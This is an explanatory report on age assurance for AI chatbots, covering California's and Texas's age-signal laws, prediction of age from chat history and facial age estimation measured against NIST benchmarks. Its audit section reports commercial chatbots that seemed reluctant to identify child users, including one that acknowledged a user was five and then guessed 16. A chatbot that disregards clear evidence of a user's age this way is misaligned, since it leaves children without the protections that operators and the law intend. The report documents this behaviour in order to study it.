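Training a model on labels from the youngest users also raises a legal problem. The FTC has announced a lenient enforcement policy for operators that collect children's data to check their age. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) notes that the policy covers checking the individual user and does not provide for using children's information to train age estimation algorithms. COPPA covers only children under 13, so the problem is smaller for a model that separates older teenagers from adults.

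### California's signal, step by step

An *age signal* is a message from a phone, computer or app store that gives an app the user's age range. The app no longer has to rely on its own form, and a parent can enter a child's age once for every app on the device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, requires these signals from January 1, 2027. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025 with the support of large technology companies, according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. He signed amendments in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

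Suppose a mother buys a phone for her 11-year-old daughter.

1. When the mother sets up the phone, the operating system must ask for the birth date or age of its *primary user*, which is the daughter. The law expects an adult to answer. It requires no identity document or face scan, as IEEE Standards Association's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill* notes.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
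3. When the daughter installs a chatbot app and opens it, the developer must request the signal from the operating system or the app store. It receives "under 13", without her name or date of birth.
4. The law now treats the developer as having actual knowledge of her age range, even if it ignores the signal.

The Act sets no rules on what an 11-year-old may see. Its effect comes from other laws, such as COPPA, whose duties depend on actual knowledge of a user's age. Because developers must request the age signal, they have much less to gain from not checking users' ages closely.

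The developer must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless it has "clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different. The law's examples are ages that the account holder has shared, such as for a child's profile within a family account. It is unclear whether hints in a conversation or a high score from a prediction model would also count, and a cautious chatbot operator will have to decide before a court has ruled on the question.

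The law bars developers from prompting users to change their age information, which rules out the sort of messages that eSafety criticised in Australia. The signal gives an age range, not a birthday, so a developer who stores "16 to 17" will not know when the user turns 18. The law lets developers request a fresh signal periodically, and those whose apps have a teen version should do so. Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to offer a way of entering an age on devices already in use before that year.

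Penalties reach $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Developers who make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

### Texas, and Apple's and Google's interfaces

The Texas App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420, requires more of app stores. They must verify ages by "commercially reasonable methods", link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's permission before the minor downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. Developers can request a user's age range from the store. Age signals in Texas may therefore be based on better evidence than those in California, depending on which verification methods count as reasonable.

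Judge Robert Pitman blocked Texas's app store age verification law on December 23, 2025, just over a week before it was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Enjoins Enforcement of Texas App Store Age Verification Law* (2025). Aggregoctt's *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* quotes him comparing the law to making every bookstore check every customer's age at the door. On June 4, 2026, a federal appeals court lifted his injunction during the appeal and indicated that Texas would probably win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). On July 6, in a one-sentence order, the Supreme Court declined to intervene.

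Much of the dispute is about what an app store does. The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the law, argues in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026) that the appeals court wrongly treated app stores as engaging only in commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly. If an app store is more like Pitman's bookstore, the law is more likely to be struck down. None of these orders finally settled whether the law is constitutional, but it was enforceable while the appeal continued. Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026) therefore told companies that had shelved their preparations to resume them. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws.

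In response to the Texas law, Apple built a software interface called Declared Age Range and Google built one called Play Age Signals, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*. Both can return an age range with some indication of where it came from. Apple's shows whether the user or a guardian declared the age, and Google's distinguishes a verified adult from a user whose account a parent supervises. An operator should store this detail with the range, because "18 or over" is much more reliable after a check than when the user has only claimed it.

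A service can also get a user's age from a supervised account, which requires no new law. Google's Family Link connects a child's account to a parent's, and YouTube admits children under 13 if their accounts are linked this way. In 2024, Australian account holders whom Google suspected of being under 13 had 14 days to add a parent's supervision or prove their age with government identification or a credit card.

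A parent usually knows a child's age, but may not enter it truthfully. In eSafety's 2024 survey, 77% of the 8-to-12-year-olds with their own social media accounts had help setting up at least one, mostly from parents. eSafety also cites British research in which some parents agreed to enter a false age because they feared their child would struggle socially. Parents may be more careful when they enter an age on a phone, because a false one weakens the protections in every app that relies on the signal. California's system has not started, so it is too early to know whether they will be.

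### Where signals fail

Even if the mother has entered her daughter's true age on the girl's phone and her tablet, the chatbot's operator can still receive the wrong signal, or none.

| Who is chatting, and where | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The girl, in the app on her phone | Under 13 | Correct |
| The girl, in the app on her mother's laptop | 18 or over | Missed minor |
| The girl, on the chatbot's website without signing in | None | Age unknown |
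| Her father, in the app on her tablet | Under 13 | Flagged adult |
| Her brother, 15, on a phone he set up with a false birth date | 18 or over | Missed minor |

Account sharing is common among younger children. In eSafety's 2024 survey, 54% of the 8-to-12-year-olds who used social media had used a parent's account. Under California's law, the age signal describes the primary user of a device, and the law imposes no liability when somebody else uses it. A chatbot app could reduce the problem by offering separate profiles for family members, but only if the child uses the right one.

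The browser gap is larger for chatbots than for apps such as games, because most chatbots work just as well on a website. An earlier version of California's amendments would have extended the signal to browsers and websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation dropped its opposition after legislators removed that part, which it had called a "massive expansion" of the law's privacy and security risks (EFF, 2026). The objection has force, since a signal available to every website would reveal a child's age range far more widely. But under the narrower law, the girl can easily avoid the signal by opening a new account in a browser, which leaves the developer with only her own answer about her age. If she signs in on the website with the account from her phone, the developer still counts as knowing her age range.

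Chatbots inside other companies' products may not receive the age signal either. The company that owns the app receives it, but cannot share it with a third party for purposes the law does not require. It is therefore unclear whether the company can pass the user's age range to its chatbot supplier, and it may have to choose the teen settings itself. California also exempts operating systems under open-source licences, so a Linux laptop does not have to send an age signal.

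The brother's case is the hardest to fix, because his phone only passed on an age that someone declared. The signal looks more official than a box on a sign-up form, and the law gives it more weight, but nobody has checked it. An operator can accept "under 18" from a phone with some confidence, but if it accepts "18 or over" as sufficient for sexual role-play, it is relying on a date that someone entered when the phone was new.

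## Predicting age from chat history and account behaviour

Age prediction estimates a user's age from hints in their chat history and account behaviour. Any conversation may add a hint, so the estimate can change over time, unlike an age entered when a phone is set up. To build such a system, an operator gathers signals, finds accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, trains or instructs a model, and decides which scores to treat as a minor's. It then repeats the prediction as the history grows.

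### Signals

Researchers were predicting age from online writing long before ChatGPT. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found around 60 articles that inferred age from language on Twitter, websites, smartphones and email, often with at least 70% accuracy.

Some of this work came from health researchers who wanted to know whether public campaigns were reaching teenagers. In *Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features*, Morgan-Lopez, Kim and colleagues (2017) found people whose birthday messages gave their age, collected up to 200 recent tweets from each, and sorted them into three groups: 13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 or older. Predictions based only on account data, such as the number of followers, were correct for 60% of users, compared with 72% for language alone and 74% for both together. The best single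 predictor that a user was a teenager was a recently opened account, and the word "school" also ranked high.

Those totals don't show the errors that matter for an age threshold of 18. The combined model placed 51 of 206 teenagers, about a quarter, in an adult group. It also flagged 16% of users aged 18 to 24 and 11% of older users as minors.

*Predicting Age Groups of Reddit Users Based on Posting Behavior and Metadata* (Chew, Kery and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could separate users aged 13 to 17, 18 to 20, and 21 to 54. The models often confused the middle group with one of the other two, so the researchers merged it with the youngest group and separated users under 21 from those aged 21 to 54. Even then, the final model correctly identified 89% of the younger group but only 63% of the older one. It used 15 of the 1,523 signals the researchers had prepared. The most useful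 was the number of sentences per comment, which was lower for younger users. The researchers had expected emoji use to help, but it did not.

A chatbot has no followers or discussion groups to analyse, but its users write more about their own lives. The table lists the main signals and how each can mislead.

| Signal | How it can suggest a minor | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| School references | Homework, teachers, an exam timetable | Parents, teachers and university students mention them too |
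| Topics and interests | Children's programmes and games | Many adults enjoy them, and tastes change quickly |
| Writing style | Short messages, misspellings, slang | Some adults write this way, and some teenagers write formally |
| Hours of use | Silence during lessons, activity after school | Shift work, holidays and wrong time zones |
| Account age | A recently opened account | Every new adult customer has one |
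| Declared age | An age under the line | An age over the line is weak evidence |

Users rarely state their age directly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users had donated for research. About a third contained personal information, most often about work or education, but only about one message in 200 revealed an age. A system that relies on users stating their age will therefore miss many users.

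### Labels

A model trained on accounts labelled "minor" or "adult" also learns any mistakes in the labels, such as "adult" labels on minors who declared themselves adults. Researchers without access to sign-up forms have usually relied on posts such as "I'm 15" or "happy 16th birthday". These labels are more often right, but people whose ages appear in posts are an unusual group.

*Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* shows that people who state their age online can be an unrepresentative sample. Of the 3,981 Twitter users classed as depressed, 822 (21%) stated their age, compared with 239 of the 4,789 users (5%) in the comparison group. The depressed users who gave an age were also younger, with a median age of 17 against 19. A model trained on such a sample could learn to treat distress as a sign of youth and flag unhappy adults as minors, which would be a serious fault in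 a chatbot that people turn to for comfort.

An operator can also use the results of its own face or document checks. These ages are more reliable, but the people who complete a check are mostly adults who want the adult version. A 16-year-old whom the system already treats as an adult has no reason to take a check, so the operator would collect many examples of adults wrongly flagged as minors and hardly any of minors it missed. To find such minors, it probably needs to recruit families who agree to share a teenager's chats along with a confirmed age.

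Once engineers have labelled data, they can train a conventional classifier, as the Twitter and Reddit researchers did, or give a large language model the conversation and ask it to judge the user's age. A language model needs few labelled examples to get started, but testing it takes as many as testing a conventional classifier.

### Scores, refusals and revisions

A model's score is easiest to use when it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the accounts scored at 0.8 belong to minors. Language models can produce a percentage when prompted, but it may bear little relation to the actual share of minors.

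Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers written by people aged 17, 28 and 45 and asked them to match each answer to its writer. Higher stated confidence went with more correct matches for only one model, and only weakly. Three others stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Three answers are too few to show how common this problem is, but the results give operators good reason to test a model's stated confidence against known ages before basing a threshold on it.

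The operator also has to decide what happens when the model gives no answer. In Stewart and colleagues' tests on children's speech, the highest error rate was 42.5%, from an OpenAI audio model that heard six-second clips of 8- to 11-year-olds. That figure excludes the model's many refusals. A product that treated the speaker as a child whenever the model refused would have misclassified 14.7% of the children, and treating those speakers as adults would have raised the share to 80.1%.

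Predictions are poor when the history is short. Stewart and colleagues also gave the models written transcripts of the children's speech, which is all that some voice products pass to a language model. Gemini's average estimate for these children was 11.3 years with 30 seconds of speech and 16.2 years with six seconds.

Longer chat histories make age prediction somewhat more accurate. Zaman and Garimella took the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which users described their own demographics. They had an open language model, Llama 3.3, assign each user to one of four age brackets. The model was right 43% of the time with the first 5% of a history and 52% of the time with the full history. Always choosing the largest bracket would have been right 40% of the time.

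The improvement was also uneven, with accuracy back at 43% when 65% of the history was used. An operator that acted on each new prediction would move some users back and forth between the adult and teen versions, so it is sensible to wait until several predictions agree.

Old messages can also make a user seem younger than they are, because an 18-year-old's history includes things they wrote at 15. Chew and colleagues left out older posts for this reason. They also cite research showing that language-based age models become less accurate unless they are retrained, which engineers call *drift*, and that young people's language changes faster than older people's. For example, a game that suggests a user is 10 today may suggest a user is 14 in four years.

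An age check can also stop working when a supplier changes its model. OpenAI retired the audio model in May 2026, while Stewart and colleagues were still collecting data. Its successor refused all 924 of their questions about whether a child was over 13. Ordinary monitoring would not have caught this, because the refusals arrived as normal replies with no error message.

### Whose age does the cue describe?

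Linking each cue to the person it describes is called *speaker binding*. Klein, Magge and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2022) used an early version in *ReportAGE*. They searched Twitter for posts that mentioned an age, labelled 11,000 tweets by hand, and trained a classifier to pick out the posts in which the writers gave their own age. The task is harder in a chat, where the cues are often indirect and may be many messages apart.

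Zhang and colleagues set strict rules for what counts as evidence of a user's present age. They exclude cues about a child, a pupil, a quoted person or the user's younger self, as well as guesses the assistant made earlier in the chat. Facts that clearly describe the user's current life take priority, and emotional tone or family conflict counts only if several such signs agree.

Clues also differ in strength. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, used a language model to pick out Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. Its prompt treats a stated age, a reference to middle or high school, and parental control as strong clues. Other clues include homework, exams and teachers. Slang and emotional tone are weak clues and never enough by themselves. The model should answer "teenager" if it finds a direct statement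 of age, one very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues.

Suppose someone spends an evening talking to an assistant inside another company's app, so the text is the only evidence of their age. This invented example lists what the user mentions, in order.

| What the user mentions | Whom it describes | What it suggests about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Needs ten fractions questions for an 11-year-old | A child, pupil or sibling | Very little |
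| Types in lower case, with slang | The user | Too weak to count |
| Was bullied at 13 and still thinks about it | The user's past self | Is probably older than 13 |
| Works in a café on Saturdays | The user | Could be 16 or 40 |
| Has a chemistry exam on Tuesday | The user | Is studying, at school or university |
| Loses their phone at eleven on school nights, on their mother's orders | The user | Is probably a minor |

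A system that counted keywords would find "11", "fractions", "13" and "school", and might conclude that the user was under 13. Speaker binding removes most of that evidence. The exam and the mother's rule remain, and together they meet the Reddit prompt's test for a teenager.

This conclusion is reasonable but could easily be wrong, because many students turn 18 before they finish school and every cue in the table would fit one of them. If the user then mentioned voting last week, the system should change its answer, since voting is much better evidence of legal age than a household rule about phones. Without such evidence, the teen version with an easy way to appeal seems right, but closing the account would not be justified.

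### What five chatbots guessed

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, an audit published in February 2026, tested how well five chatbots pick up such cues without special instructions. The auditors used the public websites without signing in, so the chatbots had no account data. A script opened a private browser window, typed a message that hinted at or stated an age, and then asked, "How old do you think I am and why? Give me a number." Finally, it requested a poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still respond.

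In short chats, the script included one cue about the user's age. In long chats, it included six hints, then five explicit statements such as a birthday or school grade, and it prompted the chatbot for an age estimate after every message. The table shows how often the chatbots estimated that a simulated child was under 13.

| Age in the script | After one hint | After six hints | After one explicit statement |
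|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% | 92% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% | 95% |
| 11 | 3% | 7% | 96% |
| All | 19% | 42% | 93% |

For 11-year-olds, one guess in 15 chats was correct after six hints. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result is easy to understand. The 11-year-old's messages are correctly spelt questions about algebra, cells, *Among Us* and *The Legend of Zelda*, and an adult could have written any of them. The five-year-old's messages, by contrast, are full of mistakes such as "i lik pepa pig".

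The chatbots did much better with older users. After one hint, they placed teenagers correctly in 78% of checks and adults in 79%. They could evidently tell the two groups apart. A habit of guessing high cannot fully explain their accuracy with adults, because a chatbot that took everyone for an adult would have been wrong about every teenager.

However, the scripts made the teenager and the adult fairly easy to identify. The teenager asks about college essays, the SAT and the prom, and the adult asks about retirement savings and rejecting a job applicant. Few of the children's hints were as revealing. A chatbot that assumes the user is an adult unless it sees strong evidence otherwise would produce roughly this pattern of high scores for teenagers and adults and low scores for older children.

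The auditors suspect a worse problem, which they call "willful ignorance". The chatbots guessed an age more often when hints pointed to a teenager or an adult (61% to 73% of the time) than when they pointed to a child (46% to 52%). Meta AI's guesses for the five-year-old stayed above 20 until the script stated the age. In one chat, ChatGPT acknowledged a birthday that made the user five, then guessed 16 in its next reply. The chatbots also used childish language in about 30% of their replies to supposed children, sometimes well before they guessed a young age.

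That last observation is less informative than the unequal willingness to guess, since a chatbot may copy a user's spelling and tone without estimating their age. The unequal willingness could come from a company's wish to avoid knowing about children, or from training that discourages models from calling an adult a child. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The audit does show that a chatbot's instructions make a large difference. The auditors built their own chatbot on Google's Gemini 3 and told it to keep a running estimate of the user's age and to end the chat once it was very confident that the user was under 13. The chatbot ended 59 of 60 short chats that contained an explicit statement, but only 6 of 72 that contained a single hint, all with the five-year-old. In the long chats, it ended every child's conversation before the fourth age question, including the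 11-year-olds'.

Such models can therefore infer more than the commercial chatbots' low scores suggest. But the scripts included no adult who watches *Peppa Pig* with a toddler or plays *Zelda*, so the audit cannot show how many adults would be excluded by a system that acts this readily.

### A structured method and its test

Adults of this kind, including university students preparing for exams and young people with problems much like a teenager's, are central to *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue* (Zhang et al., October 2026). The study uses 8,328 synthetic Chinese dialogues. About half are based on anonymised requests for emotional support, and the rest on the contents of school textbooks and adult courses.

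The researchers compared two ways of using the same small Gemini model. In the direct method, the model received the dialogue and a careful prompt. In the structured method, it also had to quote the dialogue to support each decisive claim, identify whom each cue described, list the evidence for a minor and for an adult separately, and explain how it resolved any conflict. The system also retrieved similar past cases, but the model could use them only to check its consistency.

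The main result is an *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged users who are minors, and *recall*, the share of minors whom the system flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect system and low if either precision or recall is low, so a system cannot get a high score by flagging everybody or by flagging only the most obvious children.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed minors (of 833) | Flagged adults (of 832) |
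|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 83.2% | 88.2% | 0.856 | about 98 | about 149 |
| Structured method | 93.6% | 90.4% | 0.920 | about 80 | about 52 |

The two right-hand columns are calculated from the published precision and recall. The structure mostly reduced errors on adults, cutting the number flagged by about two thirds but the number of missed minors by less than a fifth. Removing the past cases and other background information more than doubled the number of flagged adults. Dropping the requirement to tie claims to the dialogue raised the number of missed minors from 80 to about 116.

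The system treats a user as an adult when it finds too little evidence. This default suits a benchmark with only two answers, but an operator could instead ask the user a question or keep the teen settings until more evidence arrives.

The method did less well on harder cases. Fifty adults judged 40 of the dialogues, most of them difficult, and were right 72.6% of the time on average. The system scored 60%, 65% and 77.5% in three runs on the same dialogues. A majority vote of the adults was right on 87% of the 38 dialogues that did not end in a tie. One human moderator may therefore be no better than the software at reviewing a disputed case, while a panel might be better but would cost much more.

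The precision of 93.6% would almost certainly fall in real use, because half of the people in the test were minors. If only 100 of a service's 1,000 users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, the system would correctly flag about 90 minors but also about 56 of the 900 adults. Its precision would then be 62%.

The synthetic text adds further uncertainty. In the study half of the benchmark, a dialogue's label depends on the course or exam it came from, which ties school material to minors by design, although real parents, teachers and adult learners use the same textbooks. But the researchers also deliberately picked adults who resemble teenagers, and many adults on a real service are much easier to recognise. The rate of flagged adults could therefore be higher or lower than 6%.

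### Real conversations and uneven errors

The donated ChatGPT histories better reflect how real people write, but they come only from adults, so they cannot be used to measure how often a model mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult or a 19-year-old for a minor. They do show that errors in predicting age are not random.

Llama correctly identified 69% of the users aged 18 to 24, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it often treated an interest in modern software as a sign of youth. For example, it placed some older users who discussed 3D modelling in a younger bracket. Mistaking a 50-year-old for a 30-year-old doesn't matter when the age threshold is 18. The same assumption could cause a 20-year-old to be classed as under 18, but the study did not test this because it did not offer "under 18" as an answer.

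Other stereotypes affected the model's guesses about gender and country. It classed almost half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects. It also mistook many fluent English speakers in Nigeria and Pakistan for Americans or Britons. An age model that has learnt what is typical of one country's teenagers may well make similar mistakes in other countries.

Lee's three exam answers show how a model can mistake a minor for an adult because of writing style. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and DeepSeek V4 attributed the answer to an adult in 90% of trials, compared with 8% for Claude Fable 5. Lee built the test around a teenager whose style was misleading, so neither figure is a general error rate. The signed originals have been lost, so nobody can now check the recorded ages.

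Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Reminding the models that people adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy from 63% to 84%. Telling them that the answers came from a community-college exam lowered Claude Fable 5's overall accuracy from 94% to 69%. An operator should therefore repeat its tests whenever it edits the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

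None of these studies measured errors by dialect or disability, or compared age errors across occupations, though there are good reasons to check all three. The auditors' own chatbot relied on spelling when it ended chats after a single hint, and some adults who have dyslexia or are learning the language make similar mistakes. A primary school teacher who asks about fractions and cartoons every evening could also be mistaken for a child. Speaker binding should help the teacher, but not an adult whose own spelling looks childish.

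### The objection to profiling every user

An operator looking for minors also has to analyse the conversations of adults, including many who would never ask for restricted content. The same analysis can reveal other personal details. Llama identified users' gender 76% of the time and their country 81% of the time from histories without any direct self-description. Zaman and Garimella warn that chatbot companies could use such inferences to target advertising, and that privacy law protects the data people provide better than the conclusions companies draw from it.

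Predicting age from chat history and account behaviour has a privacy advantage because it collects no identity document or picture of a face that the company could leak. In many cases, the operator already stores the conversations so that users can return to them.

The reply is less persuasive for flagged adults, who may have to provide a selfie or a document to regain full access after already having their behaviour analysed. People who delete their chats for privacy may also be harder to classify because the model has less evidence. And someone who lets a company store a conversation about a divorce has not thereby agreed to let it infer personal characteristics from that conversation.

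How intrusive prediction is depends largely on what the operator does with the result. The operator could delete the model's written reasoning, keep only an age group and the date of the prediction, and bar its advertising staff from using either. It could also run the model only when age matters, for example when a conversation turns to sex or self-harm. Zhang and colleagues built a separate component to decide when an age inference is justified. In a test on 192 requests, it started the analysis in 86% of the cases that called for it, and about 82% of the analyses it started were justified. If the operator waits until age matters, though, the model may have only a few messages to go on.

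With limits like these, prediction seems less intrusive than demanding a document from every user of a general assistant. Without them, the operator has built a profiling system, even if it also protects children, and not requiring a passport scan does little to justify that. Zhang and colleagues also advise against taking any high-stakes automatic action based on a prediction alone, and want people to review uncertain cases and users to be able to appeal. Switching someone to a teen version that they can leave after a quick check fits that advice much better than deleting their account.

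## Estimating age from a face

Operators often offer flagged adults a selfie check, which takes a few seconds and works for people without a passport or driving licence. But the estimate is often off by two or three years, which matters far more for a 17-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

### From selfie to estimate

Suppose a chatbot has flagged a woman of 20 as a minor, and she agrees to take a selfie. The software finds her face in the picture, then checks the picture's quality and requests another if it is dark, blurred or taken from a bad angle. Without this check, the software would still estimate an age from a bad picture, because a neural network produces a number from any grid of pixels, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out in their study for NIST.

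The system then runs a *liveness check*, which tests whether the camera is capturing a live person rather than a photograph, a mask or an injected video. The check cannot confirm that the face belongs to the account holder, so a teenager may still get through by having an older brother take it.

The estimate comes from a neural network that developers have trained on photographs of people whose ages they know. For each photograph, the network produces an age, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. The network learns to use whatever patterns in the pixels reduce its errors, rather than features that developers specify, such as wrinkles or jaw shape. This is why such networks tend to do worse on kinds of faces that were rare in the training photographs.

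Some products return an age with a decimal, such as 21.4, and others return a whole number. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining facial age estimation* that the estimate normally comes with a margin, so 25 plus or minus two means between 23 and 27. The operator then applies its own rule to turn the estimate into a decision.

Comparing an estimated age with a threshold is easy to get slightly wrong. Unissey, a French developer, gave NIST a prototype that estimated ages in whole years and a separate yes-or-no function meant to pass anyone estimated at 25 or above. The function passed only people estimated *above* 25, so its effective threshold was 26. On photographs from immigration offices, this cut the share of 14- to 17-year-old boys who passed from 10.7% to 6.1%. A buyer who compared the two results could easily have mistaken the difference for better software. The other five developers compared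 their age estimates with the threshold, and Hanaoka and colleagues found no evidence that a purpose-built yes-or-no classifier does better.

The system can delete the photograph after estimating the person's age, because the method no longer needs it. An operator has to require this deletion by contract and inspect whether the company carries it out.

### What happens to the photograph

Age estimation is different from facial recognition, although many people use the latter term for any face scan. Age estimation needs only one picture and produces no name. Recognition compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, so it needs a stored picture or a record derived from one. Developers train it on pairs of photographs labelled by identity. Matching a selfie to a passport photograph is recognition, even when the purpose is to check an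 age.

The distinction between estimating age and recognizing a face protects users only if the company deletes the picture. A company that keeps a selfie can run facial recognition software on it later, even if it collected the selfie only to estimate age.

An operator can reduce this risk by running the estimate on the user's own device. The photograph never has to leave the device, and the operator receives only an age or a yes-or-no answer. The American company Incode released such a product in July 2026, according to *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device* (McConvey, 2026). Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported in January that the Swiss company Privately had deployed device-based tools in more than 100 countries.

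Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The six prototypes in NIST's first report took 27 to 268 milliseconds per photograph on one core of a server chip. Size was more of a problem, because their files were roughly 190 to 950 megabytes, which is a lot to add to a chatbot app. Products designed for phones are presumably smaller.

The harder problem is trust. If the estimate runs on the phone, the operator has to trust a result from a device that the user controls and may have tampered with. If it runs on a server, the user has to trust the company to delete the picture. The risk of tampering seems acceptable for a general assistant, where a minor mistaken for an adult gets a somewhat less guarded version. An app that offers sexual role-play has a stronger case for using a server.

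### NIST's test and the Challenge 25 measure

NIST opened its continuing evaluation to developers in September 2023. Developers submit software for free, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers never see. About 6.2 million come from visa applications in Mexico, 2.7 million from webcams at US border crossings, 1.5 million from police bookings and 1.1 million from US immigration offices. The border and immigration office photographs include no one under 14, and the police photographs include no one under 18, so NIST relies on the visa photographs to study children under 14.

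The measure that matters most for an age line of 18 is called *Challenge 25*, because it sets the challenge age at 25. NIST writes the general form as Challenge-T, where T is the threshold and L is the legal age, and defines its false positive rate as follows:

FPR = (1/N) × Σ H(estimated age − T)

N is the number of people tested who are younger than L. H equals 1 when the estimated age is T or more, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the share of minors who pass (missed minors). The gap between T and L is the *buffer*, which is seven years when T is 25 and L is 18.

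NIST's main Challenge 25 figure covers only 17-year-olds. It is a plain average over twelve groups (both sexes from six regions of birth) and uses the immigration-office photographs. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* recounts that the figure ranged from 0.047 for Incode to 0.353 for Neurotechnology in the first report of May 2024. The best of the six therefore let through about one 17-year-old in 21, and the worst more than one in three. Hanaoka said at the time that there was "room for improvement across the board", according to NIST.

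The best rate halved within five months. By October 2024, Idemia had entered an algorithm that scored 0.024 ± 0.011 (Biometric Update, *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*). Idemia's next entry scored 0.019 in the August 2025 edition. Dermalog took the lead in May 2026 with 0.017 ± 0.010 (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

The last three figures lie well within each other's margins of error, so they are weak evidence that the best software improved after October 2024. The gains lower down the table are clearer. Dermalog's first prototype let through 13.4% of 17-year-olds.

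NIST updated its results again on July 29, 2026, according to Rijo. In September, Singal reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) that the rankings change with the threshold, image resolution, demographic mix and the weight given to each age.

The weighting of ages can matter more than one might expect. Hanaoka and colleagues calculate both a simple rate and one that weights each age by how many people are that age and how likely they are to try to get in. They assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and they describe this assumption as ad hoc. It may suit alcohol sales, but a companion app probably attracts many 14-year-olds, whom the software catches more often than 17-year-olds.

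The share of teenagers who pass depends on how many of each age try. Yoti's third entry let through 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 1.7% of 15-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. If equal numbers of each age try, 3.3% pass overall. If younger teenagers try less often, as NIST assumes, 5.4% pass.

### Working out the buffer

The arithmetic of a buffer is simple if the errors follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve on which small errors are common and large ones rare. The width of the curve is its standard deviation, σ, which follows from the mean absolute error:

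σ = MAE × √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 × MAE

A mean absolute error of 2.5 years therefore gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. The chance that someone passes is then

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − true age) / σ)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

With a threshold of 18, a 17-year-old passes if the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is about a third of a standard deviation, and estimates are too high by at least that much about 37% of the time. With a threshold of 25, the estimate has to be at least eight years too high, which happens about 0.5% of the time.

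Many young adults fail this check. A 20-year-old woman passes only if the software overestimates her age by at least five years, so she fails about 94% of the time.

The table compares this model with the rates that Hanaoka and colleagues measured on office photographs for their August 2025 edition. Each figure is the share of people of that age whom the software estimated to be 25 or older.

| True age | Normal model, MAE of 2.5 years | Idemia, second entry | Yoti, third entry | Hangzhuo AIlu |
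|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 19 | 2.8% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 66.3% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 10.2% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

The bottom row can mislead. Hangzhuo AIlu's software passes far more 20-year-olds than Idemia's, but only because it greatly overestimates most young people's ages. If the threshold stays at 25, more accurate software sends more young adults to a second check, and perfect software would send everyone aged 18 to 24. An operator can spare these users the second check only by lowering the threshold as its software improves. With Incode's first prototype, lowering the threshold from 25 to 23 raised the share of 17-year-olds let through from 5% to 10%.

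### Why more 17-year-olds pass than the model predicts

Idemia's algorithm is the fairest comparison with the model because its mean absolute error on these photographs was 2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24. But it let through 1.9% of 17-year-olds, almost four times the predicted 0.5%.

Part of the gap comes from counting age in whole years. A "17-year-old" in a test may be a day short of 18, and the average one is about 17 and a half. The model's predicted pass rate is 0.8% at 17 and a half and 1.3% on the day before an 18th birthday.

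Another part comes from software that tends to overestimate or underestimate age. In the model, estimates are too high as often as they are too low. On the Mexican visa photographs, which cover all ages, five of the first six prototypes overestimated on average, by between 0.9 and 2.6 years. If the software adds 1.5 years to every estimate and the spread stays the same, the model's rate for 17-year-olds rises to about 1.9%.

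Large errors are also more common than they would be if errors were normally distributed. Regula's software had a mean absolute error of 2.2 years on office photographs of people aged 18 to 24. With normally distributed errors, the median error would be about 1.9 years and the standard deviation of the error sizes about 1.7. NIST measured a median of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The typical person therefore got a slightly better estimate than a normal distribution would predict, but a minority got a much worse one. These large errors matter because a 17-year-old can pass a threshold of 25 only if the software greatly overestimates their age.

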